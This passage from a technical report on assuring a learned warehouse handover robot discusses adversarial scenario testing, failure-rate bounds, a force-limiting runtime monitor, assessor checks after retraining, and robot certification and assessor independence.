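The plan has to specify each test case and its required result, which is awkward for a search because the scenario generator selects each case only after it has the earlier results. Stage 8 has no separate instructions for such tests. A sensible solution is for the plan to fix the generator, its limits, the definition of failure, the budget and the stopping rule, and for the log to record every scenario the generator produces.

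Teams using the pattern should take claim numbers from the new diagrams. The accompanying text still gives G8.2 as the claim for teams that rely on testing. That was correct in 2022, but G8.2 is now the claim about mathematical proof.

### Three ways to word a result

Suppose none of the 20,000 simulated handovers in the final campaign ends in hazardous contact. Whether these runs support a safety claim depends on how the team words it.

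A complete log is enough to support the claim "The search found no hazardous contact in 20,000 runs." The claim could be true even if the search never simulated a covered hand.

The team might write, "In simulated handovers drawn from this stated distribution, at most 1 in 6,600 ends in a hazardous contact." This is a claim about the controller in the simulator. The runs support it with 95% confidence if the team drew them independently from that distribution, but not if an optimiser chose them.

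The customer wants the safety argument to show that at most 1 in 100,000 handovers in the warehouse ends in a hazardous contact. Supporting that claim requires testing scenarios in the proportions in which they occur in the warehouse, as well as evidence about the real robot. Even with a perfect simulator, it would require about 300,000 runs, so 20,000 would be far too few.

Small errors in wording can have large effects. In the example by Imrie and colleagues, one requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the test results are averages per mission. An average of 15.5 could come from a vehicle that spends 50 steps there in a quarter of its missions and 4 in the rest. Another requirement gives 0.1 as the probability that the vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle". Read literally, a vehicle that collides in nine missions out of ten would meet this requirement, although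 it is clear from the tests that the team meant the opposite.

### The argument for the handover robot

The top claim is that version 7 of the arm policy causes at most 1 hazardous contact per 100,000 handovers in the warehouse. The context is the warehouse description, the force limits for each body part, and the hardware and software versions. The strategy is to argue from the warehouse to the tests, from the tests to the real robot, and from the failures found to the remaining risk, which gives six sub-claims.

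1. *The description of the operating domain includes every condition that affects safety.* The evidence is a site survey, film of workers passing parts to one another, and a review by the people who work there. The strongest defeater is a missing detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose description lists walls and doors but not their materials, although some sensors can't detect translucent ones. A description that mentions hands but not what may cover them would have the same flaw. The team can look for such gaps by asking what would change each sensor's reading.

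2. *The scenarios represent that domain.* The search needs scenarios from every part of the domain, while the estimate of the failure rate needs them in natural proportions, so the team has to defend two sets. Film and timing logs support both. The defeater that worries an assessor most may be that people adapt. After six months, workers who know the robot's timing may reach for the part before the arm has stopped, and film from before delivery can't show this. A long supervised trial answers part of the doubt, and logs from use have to answer the rest.

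3. *The generator can find the failures that matter.* Tests with planted faults and the coverage record support this claim, but a learned policy's real failures may not resemble the planted ones. The team can test that defeater with failures that came to light in some other way, for instance in the laboratory. If there are five of these and the generator can find only two within its normal budget, the defeater is sustained, however well the generator did on planted faults.

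4. *Simulated verdicts hold on the real robot.* The evidence is measurements of the parts and paired trials of the whole robot. The strongest defeater is that the simulator may miss rare failures, since even 300 paired trials without a miss leave room for a miss rate of almost 1%. Another defeater is easier to settle: the policy in the simulator may differ from the one in the robot. Paterson and colleagues describe a network that has to store its weights less precisely to run on a car's computer, and they repeat the verification on that computer. The handover team can likewise run the policy on the robot's own computer while the simulator supplies the images.

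5. *The fixes removed the failures found and created no new ones.* New variations of each failed scenario test the first half of the claim, and reruns of earlier passes test the second. The strongest defeater is that retraining has damaged something the reruns don't include. If it has spoiled 1 in every 1,000 handovers that used to work, 1,000 randomly chosen reruns have a 37% chance of missing the damage, and about 3,000 are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. A fix outside the policy, such as the contact sensor, largely avoids this doubt.

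6. *The remaining risk is acceptable.* The upper bound on the failure rate and the maximum rate agreed with the customer support this claim. But an average can hide one person's injuries. Suppose 200 workers each take 100 parts a day, and the arm fails only with one worker's unusual glove, in 1 of every 1,000 handovers. The overall rate is 1 in 200,000, which meets the target, yet that worker suffers a hazardous contact about every ten working days. The case therefore needs a limit for each worker as well as an overall one.

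The top claim depends on all six supporting claims. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 30%. But there is no sound basis for putting a percentage on most of these claims. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, warns that rough inputs such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%. GSN leaves such numbers out. This makes it harder to calculate which claim affects the conclusion most, but the team can still say which claim is weakest and why.

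For this robot it is the fourth. The paired trials can't rule out misses at anything close to the required rate, so the defeater is sustained and the top claim is unsupported. The team can either collect far more evidence about the policy or change the system. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a runtime monitor as one possible response to a defeater that exposes a flaw in a system, and the handover robot already has one.

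### When the policy has to meet the target alone

In the first version of the argument, test results alone must show that the learned policy meets the target. Based on the calculations in earlier sections, this requires about 300,000 representative handovers on the real robot without a hazardous contact, or roughly 810,000 paired trials without a miss if simulation is to provide part of the evidence.

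An adversarial search can refute this argument but can't complete it, because a search that finds no failures doesn't show how often the robot will fail in use. The argument therefore fails at the second and fourth sub-claims, which require the team to know how often each situation arises and how often the simulator misses a failure. More adversarial runs don't help the team estimate either rate.

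Retraining adds to the time spent testing. Even with the ten automated arms described earlier, a manufacturer that retrained the policy every month would be testing most of the time.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) trace gaps in safety arguments for AI-based systems to the underlying causes of uncertainty. They propose extending conventional assurance methods, but expect this to bring such systems only part of the way to the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems.

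A safety argument based on the policy alone is still reasonable for milder harm. For example, to support a claim that the arm drops a light plastic part at most once in 1,000 handovers, the team needs about 3,000 representative, drop-free handovers on the real robot and doesn't need a simulator.

### When a monitor carries the main claim

The second version starts instead from the claim that the monitor keeps the force of any contact within the limits, whatever the arm policy commands. To support this, the team argues that the limits are correct, that the monitor works when needed, that the policy can't interfere with it, and that other measures cover the hazards the monitor can't prevent. Most of the evidence is conventional, such as force measurements, the PL d calculation and an inspection of the design.

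The policy's failures now matter mainly when the monitor has to step in to prevent a hazardous contact. The tests have to show how often this happens, which cases are hardest for the monitor, and what harm it doesn't prevent.

Ordinary use has to supply the frequency. Suppose the monitor steps in 12 times during a pilot of 10,000 handovers. The 95% upper bound is then just under 1 in 500 handovers. To meet the overall target, a working monitor may fail to prevent a hazardous contact in at most 1 of every 200 challenges, because

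1/500 × 1/200 = 1/100,000

The team can support that second figure by staging about 600 challenges on the real robot, using a dummy hand, if none produces a hazardous contact. Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence.

Breakdowns of the monitor add very little risk. At the weaker end of PL d, the monitor fails dangerously about once in a million hours. If a daily self-test reveals every failure, the monitor is out of action for an average of 12 hours each time, or 12 millionths of the time overall. If 1 in 500 handovers involves a challenge, a challenge coincides with a breakdown about once in 42 million handovers. A monitor that works but reacts too late is a much bigger concern.

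The search helps the team find the hardest challenges. It runs the policy and the monitor together and scores each run by how close the contact force comes to the limit. It might find that the arm takes longest to stop when it is fully extended and holding a heavy part, or that a worker's hand can return just after the monitor allows the arm to restart. The team then recreates these cases on the real robot.

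The calculation depends on the 600 staged challenges resembling those that arise in use. Waiting for 600 natural ones would take about 500,000 handovers, more than testing the policy directly would take, so the saving comes entirely from staging them. That resemblance is easier to defend for a monitor than for a policy. The monitor reacts to distance, speed and force, and its response is the same whether a glove or dim light caused the policy to push. The team has to cover a few physical quantities, along with the arm's posture and load, instead of everything a camera might see.

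This argument has defeaters of its own. If the team uses one simulator both to choose the speed limit and to test it, the test can miss the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulated hand is too soft, contacts look gentler than they are, so the team sets the limit too high and the limit still passes the test. Frequent stops are another defeater, because workers might start looking for a way to switch the monitor off. At 60 handovers an hour, the monitor in the pilot intervened about once every 14 hours. If a new version of the policy triggered it in 1 of every 20 handovers, there would be three stops an hour.

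The most serious defeater is harm that force limits don't prevent. A casting that falls on someone's foot isn't a hazardous contact as the target defines it, so the robot could meet the target and still break bones. A sharp edge can also injure a hand at a force within the limit. The search should therefore score such harm separately, with the monitor switched on. Each hazard it finds needs its own claim and protection, such as an interlock on the gripper. If only the policy prevents the injury, the team has to make the policy-alone argument for that hazard.

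| | Policy alone | Monitor carries the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the search | Finds counterexamples to the claim | Finds hard challenges for the monitor and hazards beyond its reach |
| Real trials in this example | About 300,000 handovers | 10,000 ordinary handovers and about 600 staged challenges |
| Weakest point | Rare failures that the simulator misses | Unrealistic challenges, and harm that force limits don't prevent |

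The monitor-based version is clearly better for the warehouse robot. It uses the search for a task that searches do well, and a manufacturer could feasibly run the number of real trials it requires.

### Do structured arguments invite confirmation bias?

People who write a safety case want to show that the product is safe, so they may notice and trust evidence that supports that conclusion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all also worked on SACE, call this criticism credible. They also cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who has suggested that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost.

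The bias could easily affect the handover robot. Suppose the search reports 400 failures and 19,600 passes. Engineers examine each failure and dismiss 150 as simulator errors, perhaps correctly. Nobody examines the passes, although the same simulator errors could have produced some of them. Each decision is defensible on its own, but checking only the failures makes the robot look safer than it is.

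Some evidence supports the objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, refers to research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. BlackBerry QNX reports "some evidence" that GSN itself leads to this bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the bias among the published criticisms. It is therefore probably common in safety cases, but this is weaker evidence that another method would avoid it, since a manufacturer filling in a checklist also wants the product to pass.

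Habli and colleagues point out that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that teams write the cases only at the end of development. Writing one that late does carry a real risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) warns that safety cases treated as paperwork are likely to be written after the fact and to suffer from confirmation bias. By then the robot is built and the launch date is set, so a defeater that holds up is expensive to resolve.

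There is less agreement on the remedy. SCSC added its notation for challenges partly because Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, had criticized bias in safety cases. It also stresses that GSN alone doesn't create a good argument, which takes review and challenge. Hawkins argues that better practice doesn't require more notations or tools. Hawkins has a point, because a team can fill a diagram with defeaters it already knows how to refute. But writing defeaters down lets an assessor inspect doubts that might otherwise be raised in a meeting and forgotten.

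Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to raise doubts deliberately and investigate them vigorously. They also describe eliminative argumentation, which tries to refute every reason why the top claim could be false. This gives a team writing a safety argument a more sceptical starting point, but it depends on a complete list of reasons, and the team will leave out any hazard it hasn't thought of, such as wet floors.

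Adversarial search can help reduce bias because its score rises with danger, whatever the team hopes to find. But people still choose the limits, define failure and decide which results to dismiss, so they can reintroduce bias. For the handover robot, a second group could use the same logs to try to argue that the robot is not safe enough to sell. That group should be free to choose some passes for replay on the real robot, and the main safety case should include any defeater the group sustains.

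## Reviewing the evidence and renewing it after changes

When the maker of the handover robot submits its safety case, the assessor has to decide how much of the test evidence to believe. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because a serious problem found there can make the more demanding ones pointless.

| Check | Grounds for rejection | Grounds for a narrower claim |
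|---|---|---|
| Confirm the versions | The policy on the robot isn't the one the team tested | Only some of the runs used the current policy |
| Inspect all runs and exclusions | Runs are missing, or the team wrote its exclusion rule after seeing the results | The exclusions cluster in one condition, such as wet gloves |
| Rerun a sample | Nobody can repeat the runs, or the new results are consistently worse | The same scenario sometimes passes and sometimes fails |
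| Use a new generator | It finds severe failures across the operating domain | All the failures share a condition that the maker can exclude |
| Repeat cases on hardware | The robot exceeds a force limit where the simulator predicted a wide margin | The simulator is accurate only at low speeds |

### From the version number to the real robot

The assessor can confirm the version by computing a hash of the policy file on the robot. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and it should match the one in the test log. The monitor's settings, the simulator, the generator and the scoring program need the same check. Suppose 6,000 of the 20,000 failure-free runs in the final campaign used version 6 of the arm policy. Only the other 14,000 are evidence about version 7, so the upper bound on its failure rate in simulation rises from about 1 in 6,600 to about 1 in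 4,600.

Next, the assessor compares the log with the test plan and looks for gaps in the run numbers, paying particular attention to excluded runs. If the team left out 60 of the 20,000 runs because the simulator crashed, those 60 may include the worst contacts, since physics engines are prone to break down when bodies collide hard or get wedged together. Unless someone can explain the crashes, the assessor can count all 60 as failures. The failure rate is then 0.3%, about 20 times the original bound.

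The assessor then reruns a random sample. If 1% of the results in the log were wrong, 300 reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A result can also change when the log is correct, because learned policies can behave differently from run to run, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that simulators can too. If only chance is involved, changes from pass to failure are as likely as changes from failure to pass, so the assessor checks their direction. If nine results change and all go from pass to failure, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 512. It is more likely that the developers kept the favourable runs or that the software has changed.

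For the fourth check, the assessor needs a test generator that the developer hasn't used. It should stay within the same operating domain and use the same definition of failure. The assessor should first confirm that it finds planted faults, since a weak generator could find nothing even when failures exist. One severe failure refutes a claim that such failures never happen, but the team may still be able to support a claim about their frequency after estimating how much the new conditions add to the overall rate.

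For the last check, the assessor compares about 50 handovers on the real robot with the simulator's predictions, as described earlier. These handovers should include known failures, passes close to failures and cases from the new generator. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, vehicle authorities can check evidence in a comparable way by reading the manufacturer's test reports and making spot checks. Fifty handovers can expose a poor simulator. But even if they were chosen at random and all matched the predictions, the simulator could still miss a real failure in almost 6% of handovers.

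### How retraining uses up the evidence

If developers retrain a policy on the failures that a generator found, passing those scenarios afterwards shows that the policy has learned them, but it may still fail on new ones. The policy also becomes fitted to the scenarios, though more slowly, if developers never train on them but keep whichever version scores best on them.

Suppose the team retrains version 7 on its 400 failures to produce version 8. The assessor then runs both versions on three fixed sets of scenarios.

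| Scenarios | Failures, version 7 | Failures, version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 failures used for retraining | 400 | 0 |
| 5,000 new scenarios from the same generator | 100 | 4 |
| 5,000 scenarios from a generator the team has never used | 150 | 140 |

The first two rows appear to show a large improvement. The third shows almost none, and the difference between 150 and 140 could easily be chance. The engineers find that the old generator drew every sleeve as a smooth grey tube, so version 8 learned to stop for grey tubes. When the new generator drapes patterned cloth over the hand, the policy keeps pushing.

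The second row consists of scenarios the team held out of training. These can show whether the policy memorised individual scenes, but detecting a shortcut that works for everything the generator produces requires a held-out generator. That generator should also represent people, cloth and light differently, because a different search algorithm that used the same grey tubes would not have exposed the problem.

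Existing guidance covers part of this. SCSC's (2022) assurance objectives for autonomous systems describe verification data as a separate set used for assurance, independently of the development team, but allow it to overlap with the other data. For failures that developers have trained on, any overlap defeats the purpose of a separate set. The machine learning audit catalogue from TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a testing and certification company, includes statistical tests with independent data samples.

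A held-out generator also becomes a weaker test with use. The developers need details of the 140 failures to fix them, but once they retrain the policy on those details, the generator is no longer new to it. The assessor can use the generator for longer by releasing half of the failures from each cause and keeping the rest for the retest, but will eventually need another one.

Shared scenario collections could provide a steady supply of test material. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a European project, SUNRISE, that lets users search several organisations' driving scenarios in one place. A similar pool of recorded handovers would give assessors material that no single robot maker controlled, though any maker could train on the published recordings.

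### What to rerun after a change

A workable rule is that a result expires when anything that could have affected it changes, unless the team can explain why the change makes no difference. Applying this rule requires the detailed log described earlier.

| Change | What remains valid | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | Film of workers, measurements of the simulator's parts, and tests of the monitor at the same speeds, reach and loads | All runs of the policy, a new search, trials of the whole robot and the count of how often the monitor steps in |
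| New gripper | Film of workers and measurements of unchanged parts | Force, grip and stopping tests, then the simulated runs with a new gripper model and trials of the whole robot |
| Different site | Whether the arm fails in a given situation | The frequency of each situation, the monitor's settings and tests of anything new to the site |
| Simulator patch | Tests on the real robot | The checks of the simulator, then every simulated run that a claim still relies on |

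After retraining, the team has to search for difficult scenarios again rather than only replay the old ones. The earlier search selected those because they were hard for the old policy, and the new policy may have different weaknesses.

When a robot moves to a new site, its maker can sometimes recheck its claim by recalculating the failure bound, without new runs. In the earlier estimate, the arm failed in up to 3.28% of handovers with covered fingers, dim light and a slow sensor, a combination that occurred in 1 of 10,000 handovers. If it occurs in 1 of 1,000 at a cold store and is otherwise similar there, the upper bound for this combination alone becomes 3.28 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the target. The maker can then no longer support its claim for the cold store.

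After a simulator patch, rerunning every test is better than rerunning a sample, and it is usually practical. If a run takes 10 seconds and a computing cluster handles 1,000 at a time, a million runs take less than three hours. A sample of 300 unchanged results would show only that the patch probably affects fewer than 1% of runs, which is far too coarse for a target of 1 in 100,000.

Real trials take longer. The pilot of 10,000 handovers, which measured how often the monitor steps in, would take one robot about a week of running day and night. The manufacturer has to repeat it after every retraining, which is a good reason to release fewer updates. The manufacturer can keep the results of the 600 staged challenges, provided the new policy doesn't put the arm into postures or speeds that those challenges left out.

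### Why a small update can change a lot

A developer may argue that most of the old results should still apply because an update changed the weights by only a fraction of a percent. This reasoning often works for ordinary machinery. For example, raising the speed cap by 1% raises the peak force in a brief collision by about 1%, as the earlier formula shows.

A neural network offers no such assurance, because each layer can amplify a change in the one before it. If each of 20 layers increased a difference by half, an initial difference of 0.0001 would grow to about 0.33. Most inputs won't come close to this worst case, but an adversarial search looks for the ones that do. A tiny difference can also change a decision. If the gripper opens whenever the network's output exceeds 0.5, a shift from 0.499 to 0.501 makes it drop the casting.

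Because each movement also changes what the camera sees next, two versions that begin a handover almost identically may end it in different places.

A large change in the weights can also leave the network's behaviour the same. For example, swapping two units within a layer, together with all their connections, changes many weights but affects the output only through possible rounding differences. The developer therefore has to compare behaviour rather than weights, and the comparison applies only to the situations it includes.

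Automation could make repeated testing less work. Simula's *Automating the safety testing of manufacturing robots* describes ConCerT, a project by the Norwegian research institute and the robot maker ABB that aims for "continuous certification". It combines cloud simulation with tests on physical robots, some with deliberately injected faults, and starts with painting robots. The partners hope to cut the time to certify one module from about 11 days of manual work to one or two. According to Simula's *ConCerT*, the planning software learns from earlier results and concentrates on the most critical scenarios, much like the searches in earlier sections. If ABB's developers also use it to improve the robot, an assessor would still need a different test generator.

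Tests before release won't catch every effect of an update. Op den Camp and de Gelder want in-service monitoring of automated vehicles to give an early indication when a vehicle doesn't respond as its makers expect, including after over-the-air software updates. The robot maker could monitor its robots in the same way, using the safety performance indicators in its UL 4600 safety case.

### Who can carry out the review

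The reviewer must be able to run simulators, judge statistics and measure contact forces. An accreditation covers only the activities in its stated scope. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US body that checks the competence of laboratories and inspectors, accredits inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 and testing under ISO/IEC 17025. For example, ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) for the certification company exida covers testing within a defined scope. A robot maker should read an assessor's scope before signing a contract.

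The best-known industry scheme is the chipmaker NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which started with automated vehicles and has expanded to robotics. NVIDIA says inspectors share their checklists with the customer at the start, hold a series of audits that each end with a list of open points, and then write a report. They focus on whether the customer has integrated NVIDIA's hardware and software correctly. The customer can use the report as supporting evidence when an outside body certifies the product.

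ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) gives the lab a narrower scope than its name suggests. The June 2025 version lists document review as the only method. Many entries cover conformity with NVIDIA's own safety requirements, which draw on standards such as ISO 13849 and ISO 21448. A separate entry covers AI in safety-related functions, based on ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469. The scope doesn't include ISO 10218, ISO 13482 or UL 4600. An inspection within this scope could help show that the handover robot's computer suits a safety function, but rerunning simulated handovers or measuring the force on a dummy hand would fall outside it.

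NVIDIA (2026) reports that the certification bodies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS and CertX recognise the lab as part of their certification process. Agility, whose humanoid robot Digit works in warehouses, is the first robot maker to use Halos for Robotics. It plans to have the lab check Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity before a third party carries out the final certification.

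财联社's *德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证 生产设施投产时间有望提前30%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a concept for using simulation more directly, which TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture presented in October 2026. The concept uses digital twins (virtual copies of a site and its machines), AI agents and simulation to assess the layout of a factory or warehouse, the operation of its robot fleet and the safety of individual robots. TÜV SÜD expects digital processes to get production facilities running up to 30% sooner, and it remains responsible for independent assessment and certification. This scheme is still a concept, but it is the closest of these to what the handover robot needs.

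### What robot certificates have covered

As of early December 2026, no public robot certificate appears to credit simulated scenarios from a generator as evidence. Certificates are short and the test reports behind them are usually confidential, so an assessor may have considered such evidence without leaving a public record that other manufacturers could rely on as precedent.

The public record mostly concerns conventional safety. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* for Agile Robots covers the embedded software of a "Safety Core", with functions such as limits on speed, torque and force, an emergency stop and an enabling device. TÜV SÜD tested the software against standards including ISO 13849-1 and the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1. The listed functions correspond to the handover robot's monitor, not its arm policy.

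Some humanoid robots also have certificates. RoboticsTomorrow's *World's First* (2025) reports that TÜV Rheinland's machinery certificate for Mornine, AiMOGA Robotics' humanoid, covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety. The article advertises certification of "both hardware and software", which a buyer could mistake for approval of the robot's learned behaviour. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports similar certificates for the AGIBOT A3 Ultra, along with one for its radio equipment. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit has approval from a test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

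Two other assessments come closer to examining how a machine behaves. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* reports that UL Solutions certified Tally, a robot that scans supermarket shelves, to UL 3300, a standard for service robots. The evaluation covered safe autonomous mobility as well as fire and electric shock. Tally doesn't hand anything to customers, so its certificate is a limited guide to certifying the shop version of the handover robot. TÜV SÜD (2025) assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept of an autonomous tractor for freight terminals, as a step towards conformity with EU machinery law. The assessment included the tractor's hazard and risk analysis, and simulated failures could be used in an analysis of that kind.

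### Disclosure

Developers guard their policies and simulators because competitors could copy them. For much of the review, the assessor only needs to submit scenarios and receive the results. Access to the policy's weights would add little, because an assessor can't understand a policy by reading them. But if the developer controls the computer, the assessor can't confirm which version of the policy produced the results. This arrangement also rules out generators that need access to the network's internal activity, like the diversity search by Zhao and colleagues.

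One compromise is to install the policy on a locked computer at the developer's site. The assessor verifies the hash, runs the scenarios and takes away the results but not the weights. For the handover robot, the assessor should insist more firmly on the training records than on a copy of the weights. Without a list of the scenarios and generators the developers used, nobody can tell which tests are held out.

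Assessors also have to keep the held-out scenarios secret from the developers, who could otherwise train on them. Sharing checklists at the start, as NVIDIA does, is still fair for a review of documents, because a company that prepares by completing its documents has done what the inspectors want.

The lack of a common reporting format slows all this down. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose reporting by component. They divide a driving test into the scenario, the other actors, perception, localisation, actuation and the control computer, each of which can be real or simulated. A report on the handover robot might list a real control computer and arm, but a simulated worker and simulated camera images. An assessor would see at once that the test can't support a claim about the real camera.

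A regulator could go further by publishing what Op den Camp and de Gelder call acceptable means of compliance, which are non-binding procedures that it recognises as ways to meet its rules. A manufacturer may use another method if it demonstrates equivalent safety, and the regulator may then add that method to its guidance. So the first adversarial test campaign that a regulator accepts could become a public template for others.

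### Independence

The developer often pays the assessor and can choose a different one next time. Accreditation is the usual safeguard against this conflict of interest. ANAB (2026) describes its accreditation of the Halos lab as independent verification that the inspection programme meets international requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. This is useful, but it covers the organisation and its procedures and doesn't verify each report's conclusion.

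The type of accreditation also matters. ANAB lists the Halos lab as a "Type C (second party)" body, a category open to organisations that design or supply the kind of products they inspect, as long as they keep the two activities separate. NVIDIA has an interest in the success of robots that use its chips, and it also makes GR00T-N1.6, one of the learned controllers that Kanwal and colleagues tested. Its engineers know their hardware better than any outsider, which makes them good at finding integration errors. But an outside body is the better choice to judge whether the whole robot is safe enough.

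Outside bodies can have a conflict of interest too. If TÜV SÜD helps develop a simulation suite and later accepts results from it, it is partly judging its own work. TÜV SÜD could reduce the problem by having another organisation validate the simulator, or by using a generator from outside the suite for its own checks.

Without waiting for new rules, a customer such as a warehouse operator could choose the assessor, pay the fee directly and receive the full report whatever the outcome. The manufacturer would lose some control over its secrets, so the contract would need confidentiality terms. Several operators could also share the cost of a held-out generator that would be too expensive for any one of them.
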